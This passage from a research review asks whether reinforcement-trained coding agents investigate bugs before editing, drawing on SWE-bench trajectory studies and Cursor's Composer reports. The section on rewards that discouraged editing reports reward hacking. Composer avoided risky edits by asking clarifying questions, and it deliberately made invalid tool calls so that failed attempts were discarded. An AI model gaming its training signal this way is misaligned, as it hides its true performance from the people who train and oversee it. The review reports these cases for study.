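| SWE-bench Pro | After training | 33.9% | 111.6 | 30,054 | 269 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the trained agent took 43% more turns but wrote 38% less text. It may have replaced speculation with evidence by running more commands and reasoning less between them. In a similar run with rewards only for outcomes, the total length of attempts on SWE-bench Pro grew during training while the model's own output shrank. Tool output therefore made up a larger share of each attempt, and the agent was taking in more information from the repository.

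But tool output could be source code that the agent is reading for the first time, or the results of a test suite that it is running for the fifth time. A turn count treats them alike. It also ignores the order of the agent's actions. One agent could spend 30 of its 80 turns investigating before its first edit, while another could investigate less but take more turns, because it edits on its fifth turn and spends the next 108 trying to repair the damage.

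The drop in output tokens is also ambiguous. Some of the missing text may have been idle speculation, but some may have been diagnosis, which an agent can do in its reasoning without running anything.

Training can also shorten attempts while improving preparation. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training reduced the median attempt from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, a 113-task benchmark unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, which tests work on the command line. In pairs of attempts at the same task, the model before training often satisfied the new requirement but broke something that had worked, while after training it kept track of what had to change and what had to keep working before it edited. These pairs come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they probably overstate how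 much its preparation improved in general.

Scaffolds also differ in how much an agent can do in one turn. Cui and colleagues allow one tool call per turn, so reading ten files takes ten turns, while other scaffolds let an agent read all ten in one. Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same model in the same scaffold, but it remains when comparing turn counts across studies.

In the second stage of training, Golubev and colleagues also saw considerable increases in the average number of steps and in the number of attempts that ended with a submit command, measured on a sample of 50 tasks. They interpret this as a sign of longer and more complex reasoning on harder tasks. But that stage had a higher turn limit, a lower penalty per turn and harder tasks, which would tend to lengthen attempts even if the agent approached bugs the same way.

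Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate 6,548 of its own successful attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20%. They selected those attempts by test result alone, without distinguishing lucky edits from careful diagnoses. The first stage of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 36%, and the second raised it to 39%. Nobody has published counts of what the agent read or reproduced at each of these points, which would show whether imitation and reinforcement learning affect investigation differently.

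To settle the matter, a study would need to record when the agent first edits the main code and what it did before then. Counting calls to a file-reading tool could mislead, because an agent that starts printing files in the terminal instead would make fewer of those calls while reading as much as before. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's model at one point began to do everything through the terminal, ignoring its other tools. Cui and colleagues' scaffold addresses this problem by analyzing terminal commands to detect reading and searching.

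### Cursor's accounts of Composer

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in agents and trains its own coding model, Composer. In a November 2025 talk, Cursor employee Lee Robinson described nearly the opposite of what the edit-first hypothesis predicts. According to AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, which includes a transcript, the model made too many edits early in reinforcement learning, some of them unnecessary. With more training, it got better at searching and reading files, and it found the right place before trying to edit. Cursor's announcement adds that Composer learned on its own to perform complex searches and to write and run unit tests.

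Robinson gave no counts, and a company presenting its product has reason to pick flattering examples. The talk also describes training only as scoring attempts and comparing them, without explaining what went into the score. The later report on Composer 2 gives more detail and describes a reward much broader than a test result. That reward covers the code's correctness, succinctness and conformity to good engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for poor tool use.

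When Cursor's researchers noticed an unwanted habit during training, they sometimes added a reward to counter it. The habits they saw included falling back on the terminal and leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Because the finished model's habits reflect these corrections as well as its success at coding, they don't show the effect of test results alone.

Composer 2's reward also includes a penalty for effort, which grows more and more slowly as an attempt gets longer:

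C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines several measures of effort, including tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty for one more unit of effort is approximately (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 0.1 and q = 2, chosen here for illustration, this penalty falls from 1 at the start of an attempt to 0.25 at x = 10 and 0.01 at x = 90.

This curve affects investigation differently from the fixed penalty per step in the theoretical model. On a bug that takes a few calls to fix, a few more calls to confirm the cause add a relatively large penalty, while in a long attempt the same calls add almost none. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones, and the curve encourages that. The danger is a bug that looks easy but isn't, because the penalty for each extra check is highest early on, when the agent has the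 least evidence.

Unlike Golubev and colleagues, Cursor doesn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards, because doing so would greatly magnify small differences in behavior among equally correct attempts.

In the report, both Composer 2's average score and its best score over many attempts rose during training. The two-strategy model assumes that training makes an agent choose its better strategy more often without improving either strategy, so the average should rise while the best of many attempts stays about the same. Training therefore apparently also taught Composer 2 to solve problems that it could not solve before, even with many tries. If training makes an agent better at using evidence, the agent has more reason to gather it.

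### When the reward discouraged editing

Cursor has also trained Composer on users' reactions, and in that training the model learned to avoid edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

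Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. At one point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking worse than editing on a risky task. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Jackson and colleagues hadn't noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

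In training on tests, an attempt without a patch fails and earns 0, the same as a wrong patch. Even an edit with a 5% chance of passing therefore has a higher expected reward than no edit. This means a test-based reward always favors editing eventually, but it doesn't determine how much the agent investigates first. If an edit instead earned +1 when the user kept it and −1 when the user rejected it, while a question earned 0, editing would have a higher expected reward than asking only if the user was more likely than not to keep the edit.

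Composer learned a second way to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, and the failure didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples. Masking attempts that reach a limit could create a similar loophole, since a coding agent that is about to fail could avoid the penalty by continuing until it runs out of turns.

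## Records of agents at work: does investigating first go with success?

Developers rarely publish what their agents did before and after training, but thousands of trajectories by finished agents are public, many of them from submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard. Researchers have used them to study whether attempts that begin with investigation succeed more often. Agents that edit later solve more tasks than agents that edit earlier. But when researchers compare attempts by the same agent, the link between later editing and success is weak, and for some agents the attempts that edit earlier succeed more often.

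### Agents that edit later solve more tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 trajectories by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combine 14 language models with 8 scaffolds, and almost all of them attempted every task once. A program labeled each step from the command and its result, distinguishing clean edits from those that caused syntax errors.

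Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of +0.68, where +1 is a perfect match), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Claude 3 Opus edited on its first step and solved 15% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 first edited at about step 9 and solved over 78%. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation also solved more (+0.50). The Doubao model in the Trae scaffold was the one exception, solving 78% while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

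These measures are crude. The highest averages that Mehtiyev and Assunção mention for the first edit are steps 9.4 and 9.5, which suggests that the count stops at the tenth step. If so, it can't distinguish an agent that reads for 12 steps from one that reads for 40. It is also unclear what the earliest "edits" were. In one published example, GPT-4 creates a file before it looks for the faulty code. If the program counts writing a new script as an edit, some of the early edits may be attempts to reproduce the bug.

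The bigger problem is the mix of models. The four lowest-scoring agents all run older models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in the same scaffold, SWE-agent. A stronger model might edit later and also solve more tasks, without the later editing causing the success. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of its tasks and a weak one 20%, whether they investigate or edit first. The strong model edits first in 10% of its attempts and the weak one in 90%. If both make the same number of attempts, investigate-first attempts succeed 74% of the time and edit-first attempts 26%, a gap of 48 points, even though investigating first doesn't help either model.

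The same data include a comparison that misleads in this way. For each of the 19 agents, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, and Majgaonkar and colleagues had earlier reported the same pattern in a smaller set of agents. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, which makes long attempts look like a bad sign. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful attempts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. This comparison removes the effect of task difficulty but not the effect of the model's strength, and the same is true of the correlations for early editing.

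### The same opening on every task

Mehtiyev and Assunção also tested whether the timing of an agent's first edit depends on the task. For six agents, they plotted the step of the first edit against the number of lines in the human fix, and found no trend. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately whether the fix was small or large, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands always waited until about step 9.5. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy regardless of the task.

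The finding is best read as showing that agents don't change their first few moves according to the size of the fix. Under ideal conditions, an outcome reward should teach an agent to match its opening to how obvious the bug is. The finding is weak evidence about whether agents have learned this, because the number of lines in a fix is a poor guide to how well hidden a bug is. The same study found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each needed a change of at most ten lines in one file and the benchmark's annotators had estimated that a person would need less than an hour for each. A count that stops at ten steps would also hide differences between tasks for any agent that usually reads for longer. All 19 agents did adapt in one respect, taking more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

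### Looking before editing, within a single agent

One way to control for the strength of the model is to compare each agent only with itself. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 126 agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. They collected 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified across 43 scaffolds. For each agent, they measured how strongly each of seven behaviors went with solving the task, on a scale from −1 to +1, and then checked whether the results were consistent across agents.

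| Behavior | Agents tested | Goes with success | Goes with failure | Average association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt shorter than the median | 103 | 93 | 8 | +0.153 |
| No long run of errors | 108 | 86 | 13 | +0.055 |
| Explores before the first edit | 40 | 26 | 12 | +0.026 |
| Spends 30–50% of actions exploring | 106 | 60 | 34 | +0.022 |
| Runs a test after an edit | 86 | 50 | 33 | +0.017 |
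| Recovers from its first errors within two turns | 111 | 44 | 54 | +0.001 |
| Less varied actions near the end | 101 | 45 | 46 | −0.008 |

Exploring before the first edit was associated with success in 26 of the 40 agents that Ma and colleagues could test, and with failure in 12. If exploring first were unrelated to success, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the agents share models, scaffolds and tasks.

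The comparison within agents covers only 40 of them because it needs attempts of both kinds, and most of the others apparently explored first every time. So agents on this benchmark rarely change code without looking at anything. But a single directory listing before the first edit is enough to count as exploring first, so an agent that looks a little and then guesses, which is the behavior the edit-first hypothesis is about, also falls into that category.

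The average of +0.026 is also hard to interpret, because the gap in success rate it implies depends on how often an agent explores first. For an agent that solves half its tasks and explores first in half its attempts, the gap is 2.6 percentage points. If it explores first in 95% of attempts, the gap is about 6 points, but then only 25 of 500 attempts edit without exploring, and their success rate has a standard error of about 10 points. For many single agents, the direction of the measured effect is therefore close to random, and some of the 12 negative results are probably noise.

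The amount of exploration predicted success no more reliably than its timing. Successful attempts spent a larger share of their actions exploring than failed ones did in 44 agents, and a smaller share in 61. Task difficulty probably explains part of this. Easy bugs need little reading and usually get fixed, which makes brief investigation look effective within any one agent. Difficulty also confounds the table's finding that short attempts did better in nearly every agent, a pattern that reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção held the task constant.

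The two studies are biased in opposite directions. Comparing agents with each other overstates the value of investigating first if stronger models investigate more, and comparing an agent's attempts across tasks understates it if hard tasks prompt more investigation. The true association probably lies between their results, but that range includes anything from a trivial benefit to a large one.

### Premature editing as a type of failure

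*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding definition of early editing. It counts an edit as premature if the agent had read fewer than three different files before making it. Fifteen models attempted 80 tasks five times each in the same scaffold, for 6,000 runs in all. The tasks include new features and refactoring as well as bugs, and they come from eight unpublished repositories, so no model could have seen the fixes in training.

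Premature editing was the most common of their 12 failure types and appeared in 63.0% of failed runs. Without the rate among successful runs, this figure can't show that early edits cause failure. If 63% of successful runs also started editing after looking at one or two files, the label would not help predict failure.

The three-file threshold also doesn't measure how an agent uses what it reads. In the invented paging bug example, the careful agent and the guessing one both opened fewer than three files, so both count as editing prematurely under this definition.

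Among failed runs, agents that edited prematurely seem no more likely than others to thrash (edit the same file more than four times) or lose context (read the same file more than five times), though the mixture of weak and strong models could hide a connection. Mateega and colleagues suggest that acting too early often leads to trouble later in the run, pointing out that premature editing occurred together with thrashing in 18.4% of failed runs and with context loss in 13.7%. But premature editing appeared in 63.0% of failed runs and thrashing in 28.2%, so if the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.630 × 0.282 = 17.8%. For context loss, the same calculation gives 17.4%, which is more than the 13.7% observed. Thrashing and context loss did tend to occur together, in 18.9% of failed runs against an expected 7.8%.

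### Whether the agent saw the fault before editing

Counting files or steps doesn't show whether the agent observed the problem it was supposed to fix. In *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers read trajectories and judged this directly. The benchmark has 105 tasks in web, game, mobile and server-operations software. In its main condition, an agent can read and edit code, run commands, and use the running application through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It tests recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.

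Reviewers identified 116 trajectories in this condition with a substantial edit. In 83 of them (72%), the agent had observed the relevant behavior before its first edit. In 32 it had not, and in one the order was unclear. The sample contains up to two failures and one success for each combination of model, type of software and condition, so the 72% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in general.

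Most of the agents that edited first looked at the running software later. All 116 agents obtained relevant information from running the software at some point, and only six never saw the relevant behavior on screen. Late observation helped in one attempt at a graphics-editor task. GPT-6-Astra repaired a resizing fault, then dragged the resized object beyond its frame and found that the program lost the selection. It fixed that fault too and passed. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 repaired only the resizing and failed.

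The share that looked first varied greatly between types of software:

| Software | Edited attempts | Saw the behavior before the first edit |
|---|---|---|
| Server operations | 32 | 32 |
| Mobile | 21 | 18 |
| Web | 32 | 19 |
| Game | 31 | 14 |

In all the server-operations and mobile tasks, part of the specification appears only in materials the agent has to interpret, such as a drawing shown in the running application. Most web and game tasks state the required behavior in the instructions or the source code. Agents investigated first in 50 of 53 attempts at the server-operations and mobile tasks, and in 33 of 63 attempts at the web and game tasks. They seem to vary how they start, investigating first when they can't write a plausible patch otherwise and skipping that step about half the time when they can.

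Wang and colleagues ran eight models with and without access to the screen. On tasks specified in the text or code, access didn't help on average. The models solved 23.9% of web tasks of this kind either way, and they solved 10.0% of game tasks with the screen and 10.6% without. On tasks that depended on other materials, access raised success by 24 to 48 percentage points, depending on the type of software. Being able to observe a fault helps little if the agent can already learn what it needs from the code, or if it can't turn what it sees into a repair.

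Agents without screen access faced an unusual handicap, since many of the bugs concern what appears on a screen. They could still run tests and write scripts that exercised the code, but 38 of the 85 that made a substantial edit never obtained relevant information by running anything and relied entirely on reading.

Wang and colleagues found a stronger association with success for checks after the edit. On server-operations tasks, agents that tried the relevant behavior in the application after their last edit succeeded 68% of the time, against 6% for those that didn't. The rates were 84% and 11% on mobile tasks and 46% and 6% on web tasks, but the difference was much smaller on games (17% and 13%). The groups are small (23 and 9 trajectories for server operations), and an agent that runs out of time is likely both to skip the final check and to fail.

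### The right place and the wrong repair

In 60–69% of failures by capable models in SWE-agent and OpenHands, the agent edited the correct functions but still submitted a wrong patch. This is evidence against poor investigation being the main cause of failure, because if it were, we would expect most failing agents to be working in the wrong part of the code.

Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' attempts at the 12 small tasks that nobody solved and compared their patches with the human fixes. The agents failed even though they found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. In one task, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and in another it didn't know the formatting rules of the typesetting language TeX. In the other ten, the agent put its repair at the wrong level of the program or misjudged the scope of the repair.

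One of the ten concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution. Each time a program saves such a figure and loads it, the library treats the doubled value as the original and doubles it again, so the resolution goes from 200 to 400 to 800. The human fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent spent 61 steps on the task. It found the right file and understood the doubling, but edited four files that control the display to stop the doubling itself.

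Such cases don't show that investigation was adequate. This agent had found the right file but hadn't finished the diagnosis. It knew which value was wrong but not which step of the program caused the error. More reading before the first edit might not have helped, but an experiment comparing the value just before and just after saving might have. Some of the 12 tasks may also have tests that reject reasonable repairs. In one, the agent apparently followed a fix suggested in the issue, while the human developers had redesigned the code.

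Missing evidence was a more common problem in *CUA-SWE*. Reviewers examined 84 failed attempts in which the agent had screen access, and could assign several faults to each. They found that the agent had failed to gather some relevant evidence in 59 and had made a faulty or incomplete repair in 61. They identified a mistaken diagnosis in only 14, although they couldn't judge this in another 20. They also found gaps in checking in 82 of the failures, but found them in 36 of 41 successes too, so these gaps do little to explain why an attempt failed.

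The difference between the benchmarks makes sense, because a GitHub issue often contains an error message or example that points to the right file, while a fault in a game may be visible only to someone who plays it. At least on SWE-bench, an agent that learned to read more before editing would still fail most of the tasks it fails now.

### How models differ in their opening moves

*IDE-Bench* gives the cleanest comparison between models because they all worked on the same tasks in the same scaffold. The table lists the three models that made the most tool calls before their first edit and the three that made the fewest. An iteration is one round of the model's work and can contain several tool calls.

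| Model | Tool calls before first edit | Iteration of first successful edit | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 11.0 | 8.1 | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 32.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 75.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 8.3 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 | 8.2 | 2.4% |

Mateega and colleagues note that models averaging at least eight calls before the first edit succeeded in 60.2% of runs, while those averaging fewer than four succeeded in only 6.9%. They recommend prompts that require reading and searching first. But the second group consists of the last three models in the table, which are weak in many ways. The Llama models began editing after about three calls but didn't make a successful edit until iteration 8, about as late as GPT 5.2. They had trouble with the mechanics of editing as well as with preparation.

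DeepSeek V3.2 prepared almost as thoroughly as GPT 5.2 but succeeded far less often. Grok Code Fast 1 had the highest ratio of reading to editing (5.3 to 1) and succeeded in 9% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest ratios (2.2 to 1) and succeeded in 83%. Preparation isn't sufficient for success, and a capable model can do well with comparatively little of it.

Premature editing was much more common in the failed runs of weaker models, appearing in 80–95% of failures by open-weight and lightweight models. The five strongest models each had between 8 and 30 such failures in about 400 runs, which works out to between 7% and 47% of their failures. When they failed, they more often kept re-editing the same file or rereading what they had already seen.

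Knowing a model's developer doesn't help much in predicting when the model will start editing. DeepSeek's two models differ threefold in how many calls they make before editing. Even the same model can start at different points on different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9 to edit on SWE-bench Verified, but in *IDE-Bench* it made its first successful edit at iteration 5.2 on average, earlier than almost every other model there. The two studies count differently and use different tasks, but a habit that depended only on the model should have been easier to recognize in both.

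### Scaffolds that tell the agent to investigate

An agent that investigates first in SWE-agent or OpenHands may be following the scaffold's instructions rather than its own habit. SWE-agent's instructions are to read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit, and run the script again. OpenHands' instructions are 16 times as long and prescribe a workflow of eight phases.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same models in these two scaffolds and found that Claude 4 Sonnet did almost the same amount of validation in both (18 and 20 actions per attempt), though it wrote more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands. Its success rate differed by 3.8 points between the scaffolds, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 19.4 points higher in OpenHands. They conclude that strong models develop their own strategy and are less affected by instructions.

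The wider comparison by Ma and colleagues casts doubt on part of this. They compared Claude 4 Sonnet's behavior across eight scaffolds and found that the scaffold accounted for 78% of the variation in a typical measure of its actions, compared with 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model's behavior depended more on its scaffold, even if its scores depended less. Both results can hold if a strong model can reach similar scores in different ways. SWE-agent and OpenHands also both prompt the model to investigate before editing, so comparing them is a poor way to learn what a model does without that prompt. Studies that change only the prompt can test this more directly.

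### Why these records cannot show what training did

All these trajectories come from agents that were already trained, and their early edits could also come from imitating other models or from the scaffold's instructions. Even if we knew exactly how often Llama 4 Scout edits too soon, we wouldn't know whether it did so before any training that rewarded it for passing tests.

Newer models generally edit later than Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, even though they have probably had more reinforcement learning on coding tasks. This would be surprising if test-based rewards strongly pushed agents to edit before investigating. But newer models also differ in size, in their other training and in how well they follow instructions to investigate, and any of these differences could outweigh such a push.

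We could learn more from the records about what such rewards encourage if they showed whether, among one model's attempts at the same task, those that investigated first passed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one attempt per agent and task, so their data can't be used for this comparison. The *IDE-Bench* runs are better suited to it because each model attempted each task five times. Where some of the five attempts passed and others failed, one could check which had read more or reproduced the fault before editing. That would hold model, task and scaffold constant and estimate the gap in pass rates on which the theory depends. It still couldn't establish cause as an experiment could, because an agent may read more in one attempt because it is lost.

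## Experiments that add or remove investigation

Researchers can measure how much investigation matters by making the same model do more or less of it and comparing the pass rates. The difference is also the signal an outcome reward can use to teach the model to investigate. It was usually small when researchers changed only the agent's instructions, and larger when they gave the agent a working reproduction test or built diagnosis into the scaffold. Most of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, where models remember many of the fixes and some of the tests are faulty. Both problems make investigation look less useful than it is.

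### Telling agents to write more or fewer tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) opens by comparing two models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of tasks and wrote at least one new test file in 83% of them. GPT-5.2 solved nearly as many, 71.8%, but wrote new tests in only 3 of the 500 tasks. Both worked in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases, but the scaffold does not enforce this.

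Four other models also wrote tests at rates that had little relation to their scores. MiniMax M2, for instance, wrote them in 98.6% of tasks and solved 61.0%. Within each model, test-writing rates were usually similar for solved and unsolved tasks.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one runnable test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, which normally wrote tests for most tasks, not to write any. The table compares each model's results on the 500 tasks under the original and changed prompts. The third column gives the share of tasks in which the model started or stopped writing tests as intended.

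| Model | New instruction | Behavior changed | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 64.4% | 27 | 27 | 0 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37.0% | 17 | 22 | −5 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.4% | 43 | 56 | −13 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 75.2% | 48 | 57 | −9 | −32.9% |

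None of the net changes is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tests were useless. Kimi's loss of 13 tasks is 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of about 1. Both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer tasks, by an average of 2.2 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of ten points, but not a benefit of two or three.

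Much of the turnover in the table is chance. GPT-5.2's result changed in 11% of the tasks where it started writing tests and in 10% of the tasks where it wrote none under either prompt. In the 376 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it newly failed 49 and newly solved 29, but it gained 11 tasks among the rest. DeepSeek had also written tests more often in tasks it solved, so selecting the tasks with tests favors those where its first attempt was lucky and probably exaggerates the apparent effect of stopping.

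New test files are only one form of investigation. Chen and colleagues counted a file as a test only if its name followed the usual pattern for Python tests, such as starting with `test_`. An agent that reproduced a bug with a script called `reproduce.py`, or with a one-line command, would count as having written no test. GPT-5.2 may have done this often. Models told to write no test files or scripts could still read code, run short commands and use the project's existing tests.

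The test files also served more than one purpose. For every model that wrote tests regularly, they contained more print statements than assertions, which fail when a condition is false. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 25 print statements and 5 assertions per task with tests. Zeller's programmer tests a hypothesis by printing values, so some of these files were probably part of a diagnosis. But on average, models wrote the first test file 40% of the way through an attempt and the last nearly 80% of the way through, so many were probably checks on an edit already made. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of some diagnosis and some checking, for an agent that can still do both in other ways.

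### Taking phases out of the plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) changed more of the agent's procedure. It treated SWE-agent's usual instructions as a plan with four phases (navigation, reproduction, patching and validation) and compared it with seven variations, which included removing the plan, dropping or adding a phase, and changing the order. Four models attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under every version. These runs and a small set of SWE-bench Pro tasks produced 16,991 trajectories in total.

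All four models solved fewer tasks without a plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the plan without being told to. It was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and especially DeepSeek-R1, which mostly went straight from navigation to patching. So some models skip reproduction without a plan, and a plan that includes it helps them.

Dropping only the reproduction phase from the plan also lowered success, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently with the shortened plan than with no plan, perhaps because they treated the omission as an instruction to skip the step.

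Changing the prompt can itself lower performance, so these drops don't measure only the value of the missing phase. Under the plan without reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and repeated format errors ended its attempts early. It made the same error in 413 cases when the only change was an added final phase for summarizing its work, which is unrelated to investigation.

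In the version most directly relevant to editing first, Liu and colleagues told agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 tasks this way, compared with 191 under the standard order. To allow for chance, they ran the standard plan three times and kept only the tasks with the same result each time. On those tasks, the success rate fell only from 38.3% to 38% with the new order. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did moderately worse with the new order, although Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first.

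Trying to reproduce a bug can also lead a model to fail. Each model failed 11 to 34 tasks with the plan that it solved without the plan. Most of these differences were due to chance, but 4 to 16 per model remained after the repeated runs. In these cases, the plan led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the model then kept revising its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly from memory. DeepSeek-V3 also solved fewer tasks when the plan began with running the project's existing tests, probably because the long output distracted it from the bug.

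Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-5 mini often skips reproduction on easy tasks and follows the plan more closely on hard ones. Their evidence for this adjustment is mixed, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found no such adjustment in the timing of first edits. On hard tasks, GPT-5 mini's successful attempts included 85% of the plan's phases on average, and its failed attempts included 62%. On easy tasks, successful attempts included 72% and failed attempts 82%. This fits the idea that investigation helps mainly on hard tasks, but the comparison is observational because the agent itself determined which phases to include.

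### Giving the agent a working test

An instruction to reproduce a bug helps only if the agent can carry it out. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving the repair agent a test. They used 80 bugs that Google's developers had reported and fixed. One agent wrote reproduction tests, and for 23 of the bugs, at least one test failed on the faulty code and passed after the human fix. A second agent, Passerine, then tried to repair those 23 bugs, making 20 attempts at each with a test and 20 without.

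With the test, Passerine found plausible fixes for 17 bugs, about 30% more than the 13 without it, and took fewer steps on average to reach one. A fix was plausible if it passed the developers' own test, which Passerine couldn't see.

The 30% figure is uncertain. Passerine fixed six bugs only with the test and two only without it, and if the test made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. The measure also counts a bug as fixed if any of 20 attempts succeeded, whereas outcome rewards train for average success across attempts. When Passerine used the test, 33% of its fixes were plausible, compared with 2% when it didn't. But the agent chose whether to use the test, and attempts that went wrong early may never have reached that point.

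Cheng and colleagues call their result an upper bound because they needed the correct fix to identify valid tests, and an agent working on a new bug doesn't have it. Their test-writing agent produced a test that failed on the faulty code for 85% of the bugs, but only about a third of those bugs had a test that also passed after the human fix. If the tests had no effect on repairs for the 57 bugs without a valid test, four additional repairs would be a gain of 5 percentage points across all 80 bugs.

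A scaffold can reduce the harm from bad tests. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a system that writes several reproduction tests, then diagnoses the bug by examining the program as it runs. With GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Pro, removing either stage lowered the success rate by 8 to 10 points. On issues where the tests failed before the correct fix and passed after it, the system solved 60.0% with or without the diagnosis stage. On issues where the tests still failed after the correct fix, the system did better than a basic agent only when it included the diagnosis stage.

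Careful reasoning about code can help even without running it. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) tests DeskCheck, a system that makes the model work through the code explicitly at four stages. MiniMax-M3 solved 53% of a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks with this reasoning switched off. The rate rose to 56% with reasoning during fault localization, 58% when repair was added, and 61% when patch review was added. Adding validation, where the model works out the expected results before writing tests, raised it to 68%. Reasoning during localization therefore accounted for 3 of the 15 points gained, and reasoning during validation for 7.

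These systems improved results more than prompts did, probably because they made agents investigate better, not just more. An agent trained in a minimal scaffold doesn't get this help, so its reward reflects what it gains from its own tests, including incorrect ones.

### When the answer is in the issue or in memory

Investigation adds little if the agent already knows where the bug is, and the issue text in SWE-bench often supplies much of this information. *SWE-sweep* (2026) instead asks agents to find and fix several bugs in a repository without any issue reports. Claude Opus 5 solved about 1%. When the prompt included information from the original issue reports, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 75.3%. The models differ, but the size of the gap suggests that finding the bugs is much harder than repairing them.

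Models can also use memory to identify the file that needs to change. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested this by giving ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, then asking which file to change. The models couldn't see the repositories, which averaged 764 Python files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On similar tasks from popular projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%. Some issues mention the file, but o3 still scored 70% on issues that contained no file paths or import statements.

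A programmer who knows Django, a Python framework for building websites, could often name the right file too, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has memorized the answer. But accuracy was lower on more recent issues from the same projects, which suggests that the models had memorized particular issues as well as the layout of the code. Liang and colleagues also showed models only the lines just before each changed passage. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one passage of the human fix exactly in 31.6% of tasks, though some of these passages may be short enough to guess.

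Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories to test how familiarity affects an agent's behavior. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. The class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, while the number of actions per attempt rose by 62% to 116%. For the two models whose actions they categorized, more than 80% of the additional actions were exploration, such as searching, reading and running small probes.

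In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. An agent that knows a project can skip most of its investigation and still pass the tests, so training on familiar repositories does little to reward investigation.

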